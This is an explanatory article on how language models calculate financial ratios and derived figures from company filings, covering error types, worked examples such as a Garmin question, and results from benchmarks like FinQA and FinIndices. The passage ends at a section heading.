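# Reliability of language models in multi-step calculations from financial reports, and how to test it

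## How a language model turns a filing into a calculation

A filing is a financial report that a company must publish, such as the annual Form 10-K in the United States. Readers often want a number that the filing does not include. An investor who wants to know how quickly a company sells its inventory, or how much its profit margin changed in a year, has to find the right figures, put them into a formula and calculate the result. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this on request, often by writing a short program that a computer runs. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the steps were right, so anyone who relies on it needs to know what those steps are.

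### What a filing contains

The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes four financial statements. The balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one date, and assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. The income statement covers a period, such as a year, and starts with revenue, then subtracts a series of deductions to reach net income. The cash flow statement also covers a period, but it shows cash received and spent through operations, investments and financing. The fourth statement shows changes in the shareholders' interests. Amounts measured at a date, such as inventory, are called stock figures, while those measured over a period, such as revenue, are called flow figures.

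Companies use the notes to their financial statements to explain their accounting policies and give details of taxes, pensions and stock options, much of it in running text. Management gives its own account of the period in a separate narrative section.

Investors usually have to calculate the ratios they use themselves. Inventory turnover, for instance, is the cost of sales divided by the average inventory for the period. In the SEC guide, that average is half the sum of the inventory on this year's and last year's balance sheets. Even this small calculation combines one flow figure with two stock figures, taken from two kinds of statement.

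### Who computes figures this way

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, released ten AI agents for financial work, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026) reported. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using other software. According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, one of the ten creates and maintains financial models (spreadsheets that project a company's results) from filings, data feeds and analysts' inputs. Another reads filings and earnings-call transcripts and updates existing models.

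OpenAI followed in September with a version of ChatGPT for banks, designed with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a banker examining a company's adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, from which the company has also left out certain other costs. The banker can trace the figure to the tables and notes behind it and decide how to use it in a valuation. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only institutions OpenAI has cleared can get the product.

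These descriptions come from the sellers, and they don't show how often customers rely on figures computed by a language model. The people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) mostly talked about simpler uses, such as finding passages in long filings and comparing the text from one year to another. But a tool that builds a valuation model from a filing has to compute figures at every stage. Anthropic expects users to review and approve the work before it reaches a client, which assumes that the reviewer can tell whether a calculation is correct.

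### Four stages, and a question about Garmin

The work has four stages: finding the figures, choosing the formula, writing the calculation program, and running it. A calculation program is the sequence of operations that produces the answer, written in a small formal language or an ordinary programming language such as Python.

A question about Garmin, the maker of navigation devices, involves all four. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it in *FINQA* as the opening example of a large set of test questions about company reports. It asks how the number of shares that vested changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the average fair value of the company's options. Shares or options vest when an employee gains the full right to them. The passage from Garmin's annual report gives no share counts for those years, so the answer must come from other figures.

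**Finding the figures.** A table on the page gives the average fair value of each option granted as $20.01 in 2006, $9.48 in 2005 and $7.28 in 2004. A sentence elsewhere on the page gives the total fair value of shares vested in 2006, 2005 and 2004 as $9,413, $8,249 and $6,418 "respectively". The calculation needs four of these six numbers as operands (the numbers an operation acts on), two from the table and two from the sentence. Only the order of the list ties 8,249 to 2005. The table also has rows for volatility, interest rates and the expected life of the options.

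Chen and colleagues' 2021 system rewrote every table row as a sentence, scored each sentence on the page for relevance to the question, and passed on the three highest-scoring ones. Newer models can take in far more at once. In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their models six financial statements from a company's annual report and had them pick out the figures themselves.

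**Choosing the formula.** Dividing the total value of the vested shares by the value per share gives the number of shares for each year, and subtracting the 2005 number from the 2006 number gives the change. The Garmin question hints at this method, but many questions give no hint, so the model has to supply the formula from general knowledge of finance. For example, free cash flow, one of the 14 indicators that Zhao and colleagues tested, is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A Chinese cash flow statement may have no line called "capital expenditure", and the model has to recognise "cash paid for fixed assets" as the same thing.

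**Writing the program.** In the notation of the FinQA paper, the Garmin calculation has three steps:

```
#0:  divide(9413, 20.01)    =  470.4
#1:  divide(8249, 9.48)     =  870.1
#2:  subtract(#0, #1)       = -399.7
```

Steps are numbered from zero, so #0 and #1 in the last line stand for the results of the first two steps. These references make it a multi-step calculation. The third step contains no figure from the filing, so a mistake in either division carries into the answer.

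An interpreter, the software that executes code, carries out the program's operations in order. Some systems also respond when the code fails. Zhao and colleagues describe one that reports an error message or a missing result to the model, which then rewrites the code, for up to three rounds. This helps with division by zero or a syntax error, but it does little when a program runs without an error on the wrong numbers. For example, if the two years are swapped in the last step, the Garmin program returns +399.7 and no error.

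The result still needs a unit. The filing gives the value of vested shares in plain dollars, but $9,413 for a whole year is implausible when Garmin's exercisable options are listed at $100.2 million in the same passage. The amounts for vested shares are probably in thousands of dollars, which makes the answer a fall of about 399.7 thousand shares.

This may not be the right answer for an analyst. Options usually vest a year or more after a company grants them, so most of the awards that vested in 2006 would have carried the lower values of earlier grants rather than that year's $20.01. Dividing each year's total by the *previous* year's value per option gives 992.9 thousand shares for 2006 and 1,133.1 thousand for 2005, a fall of only about 140 thousand. This is also a simplification, since awards often vest in portions over several years. But the arithmetic is sound in both versions, and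 the difference between the falls of 400 thousand and 140 thousand comes entirely from an assumption made at the second stage.

### Who does the arithmetic

A model may or may not show these stages, and it can do the arithmetic itself or pass it to a tool. In *direct answering*, the model gives the number without showing any working, so a user who gets "-399.7" has to redo the whole calculation to check it.

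In *chain-of-thought*, the model works out the answer in written steps. It would write that 9,413 divided by 20.01 is about 470.4, that 8,249 divided by 9.48 is about 870.1, and that the difference is about -399.7. Readers can see the steps, but the model still does the arithmetic itself, predicting the digits of 470.4 as it predicts any other text, so a quotient can look plausible and be wrong.

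*Program-of-thought* leaves the sums to the computer. The model writes code, and an interpreter runs it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed the method under this name. For Garmin, the code might read:

```
vested_value_2006 = 9413
vested_value_2005 = 8249
value_per_option_2006 = 20.01
value_per_option_2005 = 9.48
shares_2006 = vested_value_2006 / value_per_option_2006
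shares_2005 = vested_value_2005 / value_per_option_2005
answer = shares_2006 - shares_2005
```

The long variable names help the model as well as the reader. When Chen and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, use single letters instead, its score on the FinQA questions fell from 64.5% to 61.6%. When they had it write the whole calculation as one equation, it scored 58.9%.

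In the same experiments, Codex scored 25.6% on FinQA with direct answering, 40.4% with chain-of-thought and 64.5% with program-of-thought. Chen and colleagues attributed the gap between the last two scores mainly to miscalculation, which was common when the figures ran into the millions. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but the division of labour has lasted. A model that writes formulas into an Excel sheet, for example, picks the cells and the operations and leaves the arithmetic to the spreadsheet.

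Program-of-thought also makes the work easier to check. Every operand has a name and a value that the checker can compare with the filing, and the formula is written out, so the checker can dispute it. In the Garmin code, the doubtful assumption about option values is visible in the third and fourth lines.

### FinQA and its relatives

Much of the research on this kind of question uses FinQA, the source of the Garmin example. It has 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages of earnings reports that large US companies published between 1999 and 2019. Chen and colleagues hired eleven finance professionals, including accountants and business graduates, to write the questions over about eight weeks. For each question, the writer also composed a calculation program of at most five steps, using a list of ten operations, and marked the sentences and table rows that held the evidence. This is the reference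 program, and the test counts its result, the reference answer, as correct. Two other professionals answered 200 of the questions and matched the reference answer 91% of the time on average, compared with 51% for crowd workers hired without regard to profession.

FinQA leaves out pages with more than one table, tables of more than 20 rows and tables with complicated nesting, to keep the task manageable. The text and table for a question average fewer than 700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a full annual report can run to a hundred pages or more. A buyer can therefore learn more from a FinQA score about how well a model chooses a formula and writes a program than about how well it finds figures in a whole filing.

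Four other collections come up often in the same research:

- **TAT-QA**, from 2021, has more than 16,000 questions on tables combined with text, by the count of Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*.
- **ConvFinQA** sets its questions within a conversation, so that the model has to take earlier turns into account.
- **MultiHiertt** uses documents with several tables, many of them with nested headings.
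- **FinanceBench** has more than 10,000 questions and answers drawn from US filings, and Lin and colleagues note that it also tests whether a system can find evidence in long documents.

### Four ways to get it wrong

The 2021 FinQA system wrote short programs, so its mistakes are easy to follow. One question was what Kellogg's underlying operating profit would be in 2014 if it grew at the same rate as in 2013. The profit had risen from $2,014 million to $2,098 million, so the reference program divides 2,098 by 2,014 and multiplies the result by 2,098, which gives about $2,185.5 million. The system used the right operations but one *wrong figure*. It divided 2,098 by 2,098 and so predicted no growth.

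A *wrong formula* error is a failure of financial knowledge. For example, when asked how much a company had drawn from its credit lines, in millions, the system multiplied 554 by one million, whereas the reference program subtracts 554 from 746.

*Wrong composition* means that the steps do not form the calculation needed to answer the question. One question was about the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares. The reference program multiplies the number of shares by their average value at each of two dates, then computes the percentage change between the totals. The system skipped both multiplications and computed the percentage change in the number of shares. Its answer, a fall of 6.4%, was correct only because the average value was $42 at both dates.

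*Wrong arithmetic* is a mistake in the sums themselves, which program-of-thought was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions from TAT-QA on which Codex was marked wrong even though an interpreter did the sums. In 47% of them the program had the wrong values, in 33% the wrong logic, and in 15% both. In the remaining 5%, they judged the model's answer correct.

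## Choosing the right figures, periods, units and formula

Models much stronger than Codex still choose the wrong figures and formulas, even when software does the arithmetic. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about US filings. The researchers checked whether each number in the answers had the same digits as the source and referred to the right company, measure, period, unit and scope. Depending on the model, 67.5% to 81.8% of the numbers that failed any check had the right digits or correct arithmetic but the wrong meaning.

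### The wrong period

Financial statements usually print two or more years side by side, and a model can read the wrong column. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a percentage in a company's breakdown of revenue by region fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model found both numbers but swapped the years, so it reported a rise. Mismatched dates made up about 5% of the errors on questions that spanned several years, while misunderstanding the question made up 35%.

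An interim balance sheet usually compares the latest date with the previous year-end, so calculating growth from the same date a year earlier also requires last year's interim report. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, describe Gemini 3.1 Pro using the wrong date to calculate the year-on-year change in net assets at a company called Tongdahai. It compared the latest figure, 1,311.76 million yuan, with the 1,355.79 million at the start of the year and got a fall of 3.25%. The correct fall, measured from the same date a year earlier, was 4.22%.

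Period names can also cause errors. If a company's fiscal year ends in March, its first quarter runs from April to June, and companies differ on whether to name the year after its start or its end. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on US companies than on others, and traced the gap to these conventions. Among companies with a December year-end, the model did better on the non-US ones. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the data vendor whose database they used.

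### Deriving a quarter and a trailing year

Interim reports often give flow figures cumulatively, from the start of the year. To get a single quarter, the analyst subtracts the previous cumulative figure from the current one. With invented revenue figures, in millions:

| Report | Cumulative revenue | Single quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 100 |
| First half | 220 | 220 − 100 = 120 |
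| Nine months | 330 | 330 − 220 = 110 |
| Full year | 460 | 460 − 330 = 130 |

A model that uses the nine-month figure as the third-quarter figure reports 330 instead of 110. The risk grows with the number of subtractions. Calculating year-on-year growth in third-quarter gross profit requires eight reported figures, because the analyst has to subtract the six-month figure from the nine-month figure for both revenue and cost of sales in each of two years. US companies file no quarterly report for the fourth quarter, so subtraction is often the only way to get fourth-quarter figures. Balance sheet figures such as inventory don't need to be subtracted, because they give the amount on a single date.

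A *trailing-twelve-month* figure covers the latest twelve months, wherever they fall in the company's year:

**Trailing twelve months = current year to date + last full year − same part of last year**

If the company above has revenue of 250 in the first half of the next year, its trailing twelve-month revenue is 250 + 460 − 220 = 490. Subtracting 220 from 460 leaves 240 for the second half of the previous year, and the new half-year completes the twelve months. This works for amounts of money but not for ratios, so a trailing profit margin has to be calculated from trailing profit and trailing revenue.

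Tong and colleagues give the real case of calculating Dongtian Micro's operating expenses for the year to June 2025. The model receives six reports, three of which are needed, and has to apply the formula separately to selling, administrative and financial expenses. For selling expenses, the calculation is 2.79 + 4.96 − 2.24 = 5.51 million yuan. The paper's twelve-month figures for the three categories add up to 39.18 million yuan, but its reference answer is 36.06 million. The paper mentions "netting adjustments" without explaining them, so a model that followed the printed formula would have failed.

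### The wrong scope or unit

A model can miscalculate a company's operating margin by using one division's revenue instead of the whole company's. For example, a company with revenue of $800 million and operating profit of $80 million has a margin of 10%, but dividing that profit by one division's revenue of $200 million gives 40%. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) found that both human annotators and models confused segment and company figures, especially when a table appeared in a passage about a single division. Chinese filings can cause similar confusion because they contain one set of statements for the whole group and another for the parent company alone.

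NumTrace gives an extreme example from Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their holdings. Asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group held that many, but the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about group totals, the three models correctly identified what their numbers represented only 41.9% to 48.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% to 100% on questions about one manager's position. The group questions covered only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

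Unit errors multiply a figure by a thousand or more. Net income printed as 50,000 in a table stated in thousands is $50 million, or $2.50 a share if there are 20 million shares. A model that reads the table as millions gets $2,500 a share. Most readers would notice that, but errors in smaller amounts can go unnoticed. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 read a JPMorgan column stated in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million. If both figures in a profit margin come from the same misread table, the margin is still right because the extra factor cancels.

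The unit may also depend on a rule outside the table. Values on Form 13F are in thousands of dollars in filings made before 3 January 2023 and in whole dollars after that. Indian companies often report in crores (one crore is ten million). In Spörer's test, only 12 of 20 models gave the correct 2022 revenue for Tata Consultancy Services, which the company reported in crores.

The newest models seldom make these errors on ordinary US financial statements. Zhu and colleagues asked models about debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results. The digits were right but had the wrong meaning in 0.7% of GPT-6 Astra's scored numbers, 1.8% of Claude's and 5.4% of DeepSeek's. These rates exclude figures the models declined to give. Across all types of filing, Claude and GPT each declined to give about 17% of the figures requested.

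### Year-end balances and averages

Ratios that combine a flow with a stock usually need an average balance. If a company's cost of sales is 600 and its inventory rises from 100 to 200 during the year, the average inventory is 150 and the turnover is 4. Using the year-end balance would give a turnover of 3.

The size of the error depends on how much the balance changed. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, a model calculated a company's annualised return on assets. It correctly multiplied nine months' profit by 4/3, but then divided by the closing assets instead of the average. The company's assets had barely changed, so the result was 1.208% rather than 1.217%, a difference an investor would hardly care about. The same method would badly misstate the return of a company that had just made a big acquisition.

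### Measures with more than one definition

Free cash flow has no single definition. For example, a company might have operating profit of 100, interest of 20, tax at 25%, depreciation of 20 and capital expenditure of 30. Its working capital (mainly inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus what it owes suppliers) rises by 10.

- **Operating cash flow minus capital expenditure:** (100 − 20) × 0.75 + 20 − 10 − 30 = 40. This is the cash left after paying interest.
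- **Free cash flow to the firm:** 100 × 0.75 + 20 − 10 − 30 = 55. This is the cash available to lenders and shareholders together.

Both are standard, and the difference of 15 is the after-tax interest. A question that asks only for "free cash flow" therefore has two correct answers.

Even when the formula is given, it can be unclear which balance sheet items to include. One definition of invested capital is shareholders' equity plus interest-bearing liabilities, but a balance sheet doesn't mark which liabilities bear interest. For Fute Technology in 2024, Tong and colleagues add 154.0 million yuan of borrowings, leases and similar debts to equity of 1,000.0 million, for a total of 1,154.0 million. They leave out notes payable of 215.0 million, because Chinese companies normally use these to pay suppliers and owe no interest on them. A model that counted them as debt because of their name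 would get a total 19% too high.

The reference answers in NumTrace depend on 216 rules, of which only 22 come from an outside authority such as the instructions for Form 13F. The researchers chose the other 194 themselves and acknowledge that other reasonable choices would change some answers. So some of the errors that tests like this count against a model may be differences of definition.

### The FinIndices test

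FinIndices, a test that Tong and colleagues released in July 2026, shows how much the formula matters. Most of the team work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The questions use the full balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of Chinese listed companies, with up to about 32,000 tokens per question, and often include reports that the calculation does not need.

A program calculated the reference answers, and three experts then checked each one in the test set. After corrections, all three agreed on 484 questions and two of the three on another 171. The researchers dropped some unanswerable questions, which left 640. Of these, 483 require a single value, or a statement that a necessary report is missing. The other 157 require a table of several measures, often over several periods. Tables in the collection have 7.75 values on average and up to 20. A table with even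 one wrong value counts as wrong.

Each model answered the questions with the formula in the prompt and again without it. These are the percentages correct, averaged over three runs for the general-purpose models:

| Model | Single value, with formula | Single value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.61 | 64.90 | 70.70 | 38.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.46 | 65.79 | 65.61 | 38.85 |
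| GPT-5.5 | 77.29 | 60.91 | 66.88 | 34.18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.53 | 58.18 | 72.82 | 33.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.20 | 52.74 | 48.20 | 22.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.50 | 48.82 | 36.94 | 19.53 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 41.29 | 32.39 | 11.41 | 5.33 |

Every model did worse without the formula. Qwen3.7-Max had the best table score with the formula, but its score fell by almost 39 points without it. DianJin-R1, a model specialised for finance, scored far below the general models, and several smaller finance models got almost no tables right.

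The expert checking made a big difference. On 143 similar tables whose reference answers the experts had not checked, Gemini scored only 26.57% even with the formula. Many of those reference answers are probably wrong or ambiguous.

The researchers also sorted the questions by the main skill involved. The number of tables that two of the models got right, with and without the formula, works out as follows:

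| Main skill | Tables | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching stocks with flows | 86 | 55 → 20 | 43 → 13 |
| Classifying accounting items | 22 | 14 → 5 | 16 → 4 |
| Periods, with stocks and flows | 32 | 29 → 22 | 29 → 19 |
| Periods, with classification | 17 | 13 → 13 | 15 → 13 |
| **All** | **157** | **111 → 60** | **103 → 49** |

Of the 51 tables that Gemini lost, 35 involved matching stocks with flows. The models did much better on tables that involved working out periods, so they could often derive a quarter or a trailing year without instructions. Their errors were mostly in choosing the balance, average or line item.

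### How far the all-or-nothing score deepens the fall

Gemini's table score fell by 32.5 points, but its accuracy on individual values must have fallen by less. If each value is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a table of *n* values is entirely right with probability *p*ⁿ. For the average table of 7.75 values, a score of 70.70% corresponds to 95.6% accuracy per value, and 38.22% to 88.3%. A drop of about 7 points per value would therefore account for the whole fall. The error rate per value would still rise from 4.4% to 11.7%, which is a serious decline.

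The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model with the wrong formula for inventory turnover will get it wrong in every period. The average table covers about two periods, and so roughly four measures. If each measure is right or wrong as a whole, Gemini's accuracy per measure falls from about 91% to 78%. That 14-point drop is close to the 15 points Gemini lost on single-value questions, where the table rule doesn't apply. Removing the formula therefore probably lowered Gemini's accuracy by 7 to 15 points per figure, and the scoring rule accounts for the rest of the fall. The larger fall is still the relevant one for someone who needs the whole table to be right.

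Tong and colleagues also argue that producing a table weakens a model's reasoning. The scores don't support this. Gemini got 70.70% of the tables right with the formula, but would have got only about 42% right if it had been no more accurate on each measure in a table than on single-value questions. The paper's other evidence is examples in which Gemini calculated a measure correctly on its own and incorrectly in a table, but the paired examples come from different companies.

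The scoring also checks only that each required value appears somewhere in the table, not that it is in the right cell, so a table with the values for two years swapped would pass.

### Missing knowledge or misapplied formulas

A model may choose the wrong calculation because it hasn't learned the accounting, or because it has learned the formula but fails to apply it. Tong and colleagues are inconsistent about which they found. In their abstract, they say the models memorised the formulas but understand them only superficially, while in an appendix they treat the same fall in scores as proof that the models never memorised them.

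The experiment can't settle this, because the formula in the prompt both reminds the model of the accounting and shows which definition the test uses. For instance, FinIndices converts annual turnover into days by dividing 360 by the turnover rate, so a turnover of 4 gives 90.0 days. An accountant who used 365 would get 91.3 and fail the question. Some of the paper's examples of failure without a formula, such as the return on closing assets, may also be differences of definition.

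Exam questions give better evidence of missing knowledge, because the syllabus fixes the definitions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) sorted models' errors on questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. For OpenAI's o3-mini, gaps in knowledge caused 82% of the errors at the second of the three levels and 58% at the third, while faulty reasoning caused most errors at the first. That model is now old, and newer ones probably know more.

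It is easier to show that models fail to apply a formula they have been given. Gemini got about a fifth of the single values and 29% of the tables wrong even with the formula supplied. In one case, the formula subtracted financial expenses in the denominator, but the model left out the subtraction and answered 0.4 instead of 0.5. Not all of these failures come only from misapplying the formula. To calculate invested capital, for example, a model must also identify which debts bear interest. *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial reasoning, also found that stronger models failed mainly because they miscalculated or misused formulas. Each model made unit or precision mistakes on between 1.5% and 6% of the 200 sampled questions.

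The cause of a wrong answer can be hard to identify even when the model's working is available. Tong and colleagues report a model that gave 202.25% for the growth in a company's third-quarter gross profit, when the correct figure was 58.49%. They attribute the error to the model not separating the quarter from the year to date. But another table in their paper shows that the company's operating profit grew by 202.25% in that quarter, so the model may have derived the quarterly figures correctly and used the wrong line item.

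If a model doesn't know a formula, or the definition is ambiguous, the user can write the formula into the request. If the model misreads figures, labelling them may help more. In *Structure First, Reason Next*, Mishra and Anil (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, list the figures in each document with their measure and period before calculating. Its FinQA score rose from 51.93% to 58.34%, but the method also filtered out irrelevant figures, which may account for part of the gain. To find out which problem a tool has, a tester can ask it for the formula before giving it any figures. If the formula is right but the final answer is wrong, the tool used the wrong figures or made a mistake in the calculation.

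## Why longer calculations fail more often, and what running code fixes

A calculation with many steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is usually enough to spoil the answer. Running code makes the arithmetic almost perfectly reliable. How much that helps depends on how many of the model's mistakes are arithmetic errors.

### A simple model of long calculations

If a model gets each of *n* steps in a calculation right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole calculation right with probability *p*ⁿ. The same formula gives the probability of getting a whole table of values right.

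The Garmin question needs one formula, four figures and three operations, so the model must get eight steps right. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, the answer is right 0.98⁸ = 85.1% of the time. If a computer does the three operations without error, the model can still get five steps wrong, and the answer is right 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. Perfect arithmetic removes just over a third of the wrong answers here.

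Small differences in *p* matter more as calculations get longer:

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | 66.3% | 35.8% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 85.1% | 66.8% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.0% |

For a 20-step calculation to be right 95% of the time, the model can afford only one mistake in about 390 steps.

Some real results come close to this pattern. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested search rather than calculation, but each step depended on the previous answer. For example, a model might have to identify a company, find the date of an event there, and then look up a market indicator for that date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, scored 81.3% on one-step questions and 31.1% on six-step ones, close to the formula's prediction of 28.9%. Human experts' scores fell from 94.0% to 64.4%, compared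 with a prediction of 69.0%. At four steps, however, Claude scored 63.5%, well above the predicted 43.7%. The comparison is only rough because the scores include up to half credit for wrong answers with some correct steps.

### Why real errors depart from the formula

Errors often occur together. Suppose a calculation uses four figures from one table, and the model's only error is misreading the table's unit 2% of the time. Each figure is right 98% of the time, and so is the full set, because a misread unit makes all four wrong. The formula would give 92.2%. Errors can also cancel out, as when both figures in a profit margin are a thousand times too large.

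Models also correct some of their own mistakes. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, on computing MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. In one version of the test, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic. It often detected that a result was the wrong size and fixed it before answering, and taking the majority answer from three attempts removed most of the remaining errors. But voting wouldn't help if all three attempts misread the same table.

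Other effects make long calculations less reliable than the formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the latest steps helped, but this is an option only when the task doesn't depend on the older ones.

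The main MD5 experiment shows how uneven the failures can be. The procedure takes 196 calls to small software tools, and the model has to carry four numbers correctly from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per step, it would succeed about 14% of the time. On one hosting service, 34 of 105 runs finished, and 21 of those (62%) gave the right hash, which corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per step. Of the 71 unfinished runs, some of which the researchers had aborted, nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds.

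The tools in these runs never made an arithmetic mistake. The model went wrong by skipping calls or by giving a tool the wrong number, most often because it had put the four numbers in the wrong order.

### Questions built from computation trees

To measure the effect of length, a tester needs questions whose calculations differ in length and little else. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates such questions. It starts with invented financial tables in which every figure is labelled with its company, measure, year and unit. It then builds a *computation tree*, with figures at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever branches meet. The operations include basic arithmetic, growth rates, averages, minimums and maximums. The program calculates the answer from the tree and uses templates to turn the tree into an English question.

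*Depth* is the number of operations on the longest path from a figure to the answer. Looking up a company's total assets has depth 0. Subtracting the cost of goods sold and then operating expenses from revenue has depth 2. *Breadth* is the number of branches at each level. A calculation of depth 3 can be a chain of three operations on four figures or a balanced tree of seven operations on eight figures. The balanced tree gives the model more intermediate results to keep track of.

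No person or model writes the answers, so each one is guaranteed to match the tree. But Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the English questions may be ambiguous, so a model could interpret a question reasonably and still be marked wrong.

They gave two models 100 questions at each depth. These are the percentages correct:

| Depth | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simplified tables | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, quarterly-report tables | Gemma-31B, simplified tables | Gemma-31B, quarterly-report tables |
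|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 98 | 84 | 100 |
| 2 | 78 | 95 | 95.3 | 98 |
| 3 | 86 | 60 | 90.7 | 70 |
| 4 | 93 | 70 | 94.3 | 72 |
| 5 | 92 | – | 89.7 | – |
| 6 | 84 | – | 85 | – |
| 7 | 53 | – | 72 | – |
| 8 | 26 | – | 55 | – |

The paper's headline fall of "up to 51%" is DeepSeek's drop of 51 percentage points, from 77% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 8. The drop from its best score, at depth 4, is 67 points.

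The simple formula doesn't fit these results. If the questions were chains, DeepSeek's 84% at depth 6 would imply about 97% accuracy per operation and a score of 79% at depth 8. Even if every tree were balanced, with each new level roughly doubling the number of operations, the formula would predict about 49%. Something else gets harder with depth, possibly the question itself, which has to describe the whole tree in words.

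An experiment with smaller steps supports this explanation. When the researchers asked for one intermediate result at a time, the small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 55.2% to 86.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.8% to 86.8%. The arithmetic was the same, so these models had probably struggled to work out the order of steps from a single long question. But DeepSeek fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Gemma's best-known scores, 98.4% on the quarterly-report tables and 97.6% on the simplified ones, understate the effect of length. Those sets mixed questions of different depths, up to 4 and 5 respectively, and must have contained mostly easy ones. If depths 0 to 4 had been equally common, the scores in the table imply that Gemma would have got about 88% on the quarterly reports, even with every lookup correct.

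The paper doesn't mention a code interpreter, so the models probably did the arithmetic in text. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from arithmetic errors that running code would have prevented. The paper's methods section describes the quarterly-report tables as synthetic, but its results section describes them as real filings.

### Three ways of answering the same questions

Zhao and colleagues compared direct answering, chain-of-thought and code on the same task. Their Cognitive Complexity Benchmark asks for 14 financial indicators from each of 95 annual reports, published over five years by 19 Chinese companies that make the spirit baijiu. The table gives the percentage correct for three open-weight models from 2025:

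| Model and task | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B** | | | |
| Look up one figure | 89.5 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
| Calculate within one statement | 64.3 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| Calculate across statements | 6.9 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | | | |
| Look up one figure | 92.6 | 92.6 | 68.4 |
| Calculate within one statement | 45.8 | 51.1 | 60.4 |
| Calculate across statements | 6.3 | 12.6 | 26.5 |
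| **gpt-oss-120b** | | | |
| Look up one figure | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Calculate within one statement | 79.7 | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| Calculate across statements | 37.9 | 42.1 | 59.8 |

Code helped most when the calculation combined figures from different statements. On simple lookups, it made the smaller models much worse. Qwen3-32B fell from 92.6% to 68.4%, and Qwen3-8B from 88.4% to 66.3%. A lookup involves no arithmetic, so writing a program only adds a step that can fail.

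The interpreter accounts for only part of the gains. In the code method, the model listed the figures and the formula before writing the program, and could try again if the program failed. Free cash flow takes only one subtraction, yet Qwen3-235B improved from 52.6% with chain-of-thought to 70.5% with code. The model is unlikely to have got that many subtractions wrong with chain-of-thought, so listing the figures first probably helped.

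Two other indicators show the limits of code. Receivable days, the average time customers take to pay, is 365 divided by the ratio of revenue to average receivables. Inventory days is 365 divided by the ratio of cost of sales to average inventory. With code, Qwen3-235B got 67.4% of receivable days right but only 3.2% of inventory days. Zhao and colleagues call inventory days "hyper-complex", but both indicators use the same operations, so the arithmetic can't explain the gap. Either the models chose the wrong figures or the reference answers were wrong. Wrong reference answers are a real possibility because no method scored above 25.3% on inventory days.

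Code also made some calculations worse for a larger model. On the quick ratio (current assets minus inventory, divided by current liabilities), gpt-oss-120b scored 55.8% with chain-of-thought but 40.0% with code, while Qwen3-235B rose from 49.5% to 81.1%.

Weak models had trouble with code in older tests too. In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering* (Srivastava, Malik and colleagues, 2024), switching from chain-of-thought to program-of-thought raised GPT-4's scores on four collections of financial questions by between 3 and 12 points, but cut Llama 2-13B's score on FinQA from 25.3% to 13.0%.

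### How small slips grow

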